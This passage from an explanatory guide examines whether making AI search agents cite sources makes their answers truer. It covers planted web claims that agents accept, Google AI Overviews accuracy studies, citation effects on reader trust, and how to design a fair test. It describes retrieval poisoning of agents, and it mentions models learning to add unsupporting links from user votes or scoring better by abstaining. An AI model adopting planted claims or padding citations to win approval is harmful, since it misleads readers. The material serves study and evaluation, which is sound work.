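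Specific corrections reduced acceptance more. Adding one article that disputed the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%. When the platform notified every agent that the claim was false, agents still accepted it in 27.8% of their final verdicts. Both measures depend on someone having already discovered the falsehood.

More searching isn't enough by itself, because it helps only if honest evidence exists and the planter hasn't anticipated the next query. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and recommended the planted product in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times and did so in 0.8%. Yu and colleagues found that showing agents ten results instead of three barely changed how often they accepted planted claims, since the extra pages added no information about the invented thing.

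A better use of the extra searches is to look for traces that the disease would leave if it were real. A common eye complaint should appear in textbooks, clinical guidelines and the records of eye clinics. The textbooks are still available to search, unlike the newspaper files on the bridge's opening, which burned. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search of those medical sources would come up empty 2% of the time for a real disease and 90% of the time for an invented one. An empty result then has a likelihood ratio of 45 against the disease, far more than two preprints can offset.

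A true claim about a small or local subject may leave hardly any traces, so when an agent finds few sources, it can't rule out either that the claim is true or that someone planted it. Suppose three travel sites, all registered in the same month, call a bridge the county's oldest and date it to 1926. The agent finds no earlier page with that date, and a company that sells tours of the bridge owns one of the sites. The agent should count the three as one source with a stake in the claim until it learns otherwise. It can still report them by writing, "Three recent travel sites date the bridge to 1926. A tour company owns at least one of them, and I found no older record of that date."

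## Measuring whether sourced answers are truer, and how readers take them

An agent can pass every check described so far and still give the wrong year for the bridge. To find out whether a grounding requirement makes answers truer, an operator therefore has to score whether answers are true separately from whether their sources support them.

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page doesn't support the claim |
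|---|---|---|
| True | "The mill opened in 1930", with a link to the mill's website, which gives that year | "The bridge opened in 1931", with a link to a walking guide that has no dates |
| False | "The bridge opened in 1928", with a link to the register, where the clerk had copied the contract year | "The bridge opened in 1926", with a link to the same walking guide |

Separate overall scores for truth and support aren't enough, because they don't show how the two overlap. Suppose agents A and B each give 100 answers, of which 80 are true and 80 are supported by the sources they link to. All of A's true answers are supported and none of its false ones are, so a reader who opens the links can catch every mistake. B gives 60 answers that are true and supported, 20 that are true but unsupported, and 20 that are false but supported. A reader who accepts only supported answers will accept all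 20 of B's false answers and reject 20 true ones.

### Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above many search results. Oumi, an AI startup, did the analysis at the newspaper's request. It searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. Oumi used one language model to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another, its own HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited sources supported the overview's claims.

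About 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. About 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

Oumi scored correctness only on the answer to the question, but support on every claim in the overview. An overview that gave the right year and added four details needed support for all five claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an overview with five claims is fully supported only 59% of the time, and one with ten claims 35% of the time. So the 39% doesn't mean the answer itself usually lacked a source. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims.

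The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, compares two versions of the system. In October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, 85% of overviews were correct, but 37% of the correct ones lacked full support. In February 2026, with Gemini 3, 91% were correct, but 56% of the correct ones lacked full support. The share that was both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%. Longer overviews or a model that relied more on its memory could produce this pattern.

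Some answers can be hard to place in the table of four outcomes. Google's overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened on 11 May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A judge could count the wrong answer as supported, because the Wikipedia page gave 1987, or as unsupported, because the page also gave 1986.

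A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a fact-checked set that Google prefers. That addresses the complaint about errors but not the one about realism, because Google's set is a selection of SimpleQA's questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the set harder than ordinary searches. It also notes that nobody compared the overviews with ordinary search results, so the study can't show whether users would be better informed without them.

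Oumi has a commercial interest too. It sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and its account of the study advertises them. People at Oumi checked the judge by hand and found few errors, but they checked only 25 accurate overviews. The judge also had only the passages that Google's links pointed to. If a claim had support elsewhere on the same page, Oumi would have counted it as unsupported, so the true rate of support may be higher.

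### The same prompts with and without search

Oumi's figures can't show whether sources make answers truer, because every overview came from a system that searched. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Amani, Lee and colleagues compared answers with and without search. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to models from four chat platforms and let each model decide when to search. When a model had searched, they had it answer the same prompt again with search turned off. Another language model rated the factuality of the answers on a scale up to 5.

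| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search improved the factuality scores of three models and slightly lowered Claude's, although Claude's answers became more complete. Claude searched on far more prompts than GPT-5.3 did, so it may often have searched when it could already answer. The models mostly skipped the search when they could already answer, so the prompts they answered without searching were easier. The last column therefore doesn't show that answers are better without search.

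The ratings are rough. Three people rated 30 of the answers for factuality and were usually within a point of one another, but their agreement on a stricter measure was 0.005, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's drop of 0.12 therefore deserves little weight. The experiment also tested access to search rather than a requirement to ground claims in sources.

### Why sourced claims can be truer without sourcing helping

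Amani and colleagues also looked at individual claims in real conversations that users had donated. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that the adjacent citation supported had an average factuality score of 3.47, compared with 2.84 for claims with no support in any page the system had found.

The gap doesn't show that finding a source made the claims truer. Well-known facts are easier to find a source for, and models are also more likely to get them right. In this invented example, a source has no effect at all on whether a claim is true:

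| | Well-known facts | Obscure facts | True overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a source | 45 of 50 true | 5 of 10 true | 50 of 60, or 83% |
| Without a source | 9 of 10 true | 15 of 30 true | 24 of 40, or 60% |

Claims about well-known facts are true 90% of the time and claims about obscure facts 50% of the time, with or without a source. Sourced claims are still true more often overall, by 23 percentage points, because most of them concern well-known facts.

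The real data give weak evidence that the citation itself matters little. Claims supported by a page ChatGPT found but didn't cite scored 3.33, nearly as high as the cited ones. The model that rated the claims could also search the web, so it may have found the same pages ChatGPT relied on. For example, a rater that finds the county register would mark "1928" as true.

### Links that nobody opens

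A link can change what readers believe even if they never follow it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to people from a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They chose at random who saw reference links and whether those links were valid or bad (broken or invented). Links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and bad links did so as much as valid ones.

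Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, whose answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links, which the researchers had collected for other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Random links raised it less than relevant ones.

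Participants could spot a random link only by hovering over it to see the address, which they did for only about 10% of the answers with citations. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The software found even the relevant links by searching for the finished answer, so the answer was not based on them.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker effects from an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, sometimes with source icons below it. The icons made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. But people couldn't click these icons, whereas Li and Aral used working links in a realistic search page.

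People in this experiment were also poor at recognising errors. On average, they rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. One incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% of 1,000 US chatbot users said they verified at least some answers. Browsing records suggest people seldom do so through the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 US adults for a month in 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The count covers only the first three sources in each overview, so it may be slightly low.

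*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found higher click rates among 12 students who were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but even the highest rate, for ChatGPT, was about 12%.

### What people reward

Some developers use people's votes to compare and train models. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who each compared two anonymous answers to their own question. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For a sample of conversations, the researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Users' preferences were associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, where 0 would mean no association). These are correlations, and users may have liked something else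 about answers with many links. But a developer who trains a model on such votes could teach it to add links whether or not they support its claims.

Researchers voted differently on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, where they preferred answers with relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons and found that researchers favoured a wider variety of sources but fewer citations. An operator who wants human votes to reflect whether sources support an answer should therefore recruit people who know the subject and can open the sources.

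Citations can also help readers spot errors if the evidence is easy to see. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot for data analysis that links each claim to the steps and results behind it and shows them in a floating window. With these links, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation, and tended to rate correct claims as more accurate.

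Page layout also affects how much readers explore sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people who saw sources in a sidebar spent 32.4% of their interactions continuously exploring them, compared with 19.2% for people who had to expand a collapsed list. An operator can make checking easier by showing the supporting passage beside the claim.

### A fair test

An operator can test the grounding requirement itself by randomly assigning each incoming question to one of two versions of an agent. Both use the same model and search tools, but only one must have a source for every claim. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of well-known and obscure subjects, which removes the problem with the ChatGPT comparison. In a laboratory, the agent can instead answer every question both with and without the requirement, in separate sessions and several times each way because its answers vary.

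The questions should include cases where the rule could do harm as well as cases where it should help:

| Case | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | The mill's website correctly gives 1930. | Gives 1930 and cites the website |
| No source, but indirect evidence | No page dates the bridge, but a 1929 bus timetable has a route across it. | Infers "probably before 1930" and shows the timetable |
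| No source and no evidence | No surviving record bears on the date. | Says where it looked and abstains |
| Mistaken authority | The register gives 1928, but an engineer's log records the first traffic in 1931. | Gives 1931, or reports the conflict |
| Planted page | A tour company's new sites give 1926. | Doesn't adopt 1926 as fact |

The designers need to know the right answers without relying on the pages they are testing. They can invent a small web of fictional pages, as Shah and Ozgur did. But a model's training covered nothing about subjects invented for the test, so such a test can't measure how many true claims from memory the rule would delete. The designers should therefore add real questions and remove the pages that answer them from a saved copy of the web.

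Graders who judge whether answers are true should compare each answer with the answer key and not see its links, which could sway them. Miroyan and colleagues hid citations for this reason in one of their comparisons. Other graders, without the answer key, should score how well the saved pages support the claims. The designers should also list in advance the facts a full answer would contain, so they can count omissions. They should record abstentions separately and note whether the available evidence could have settled the question.

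Without the last two counts, an agent could improve its score by saying less. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| For every 100 questions | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 62 |
| Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 28 |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 74% | 86% |

The rule makes the answers more accurate, but users get eight fewer right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Count a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. The two versions are then equally good when

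70 − 25c = 62 − 10c

so c = 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53. The rule is worth having if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably so for drug doses, but perhaps not for ideas about what to see on holiday.

An operator should report the results for each kind of case separately, then weight them by how often users are likely to meet that kind of case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, the test needs about 900 questions for each version, or usually fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

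A further experiment should test how links affect what readers believe. The operator can show the same answers to randomly chosen groups, with valid links, irrelevant links or none, then ask readers for their own answer and how sure they are. Links help if they increase belief in true answers more than in false ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, correct answers scored only 0.15 points higher than incorrect ones. If links raised both scores by half a point, that gap would stay the same, and readers would believe wrong answers, such as a wrong drug dose, more firmly.
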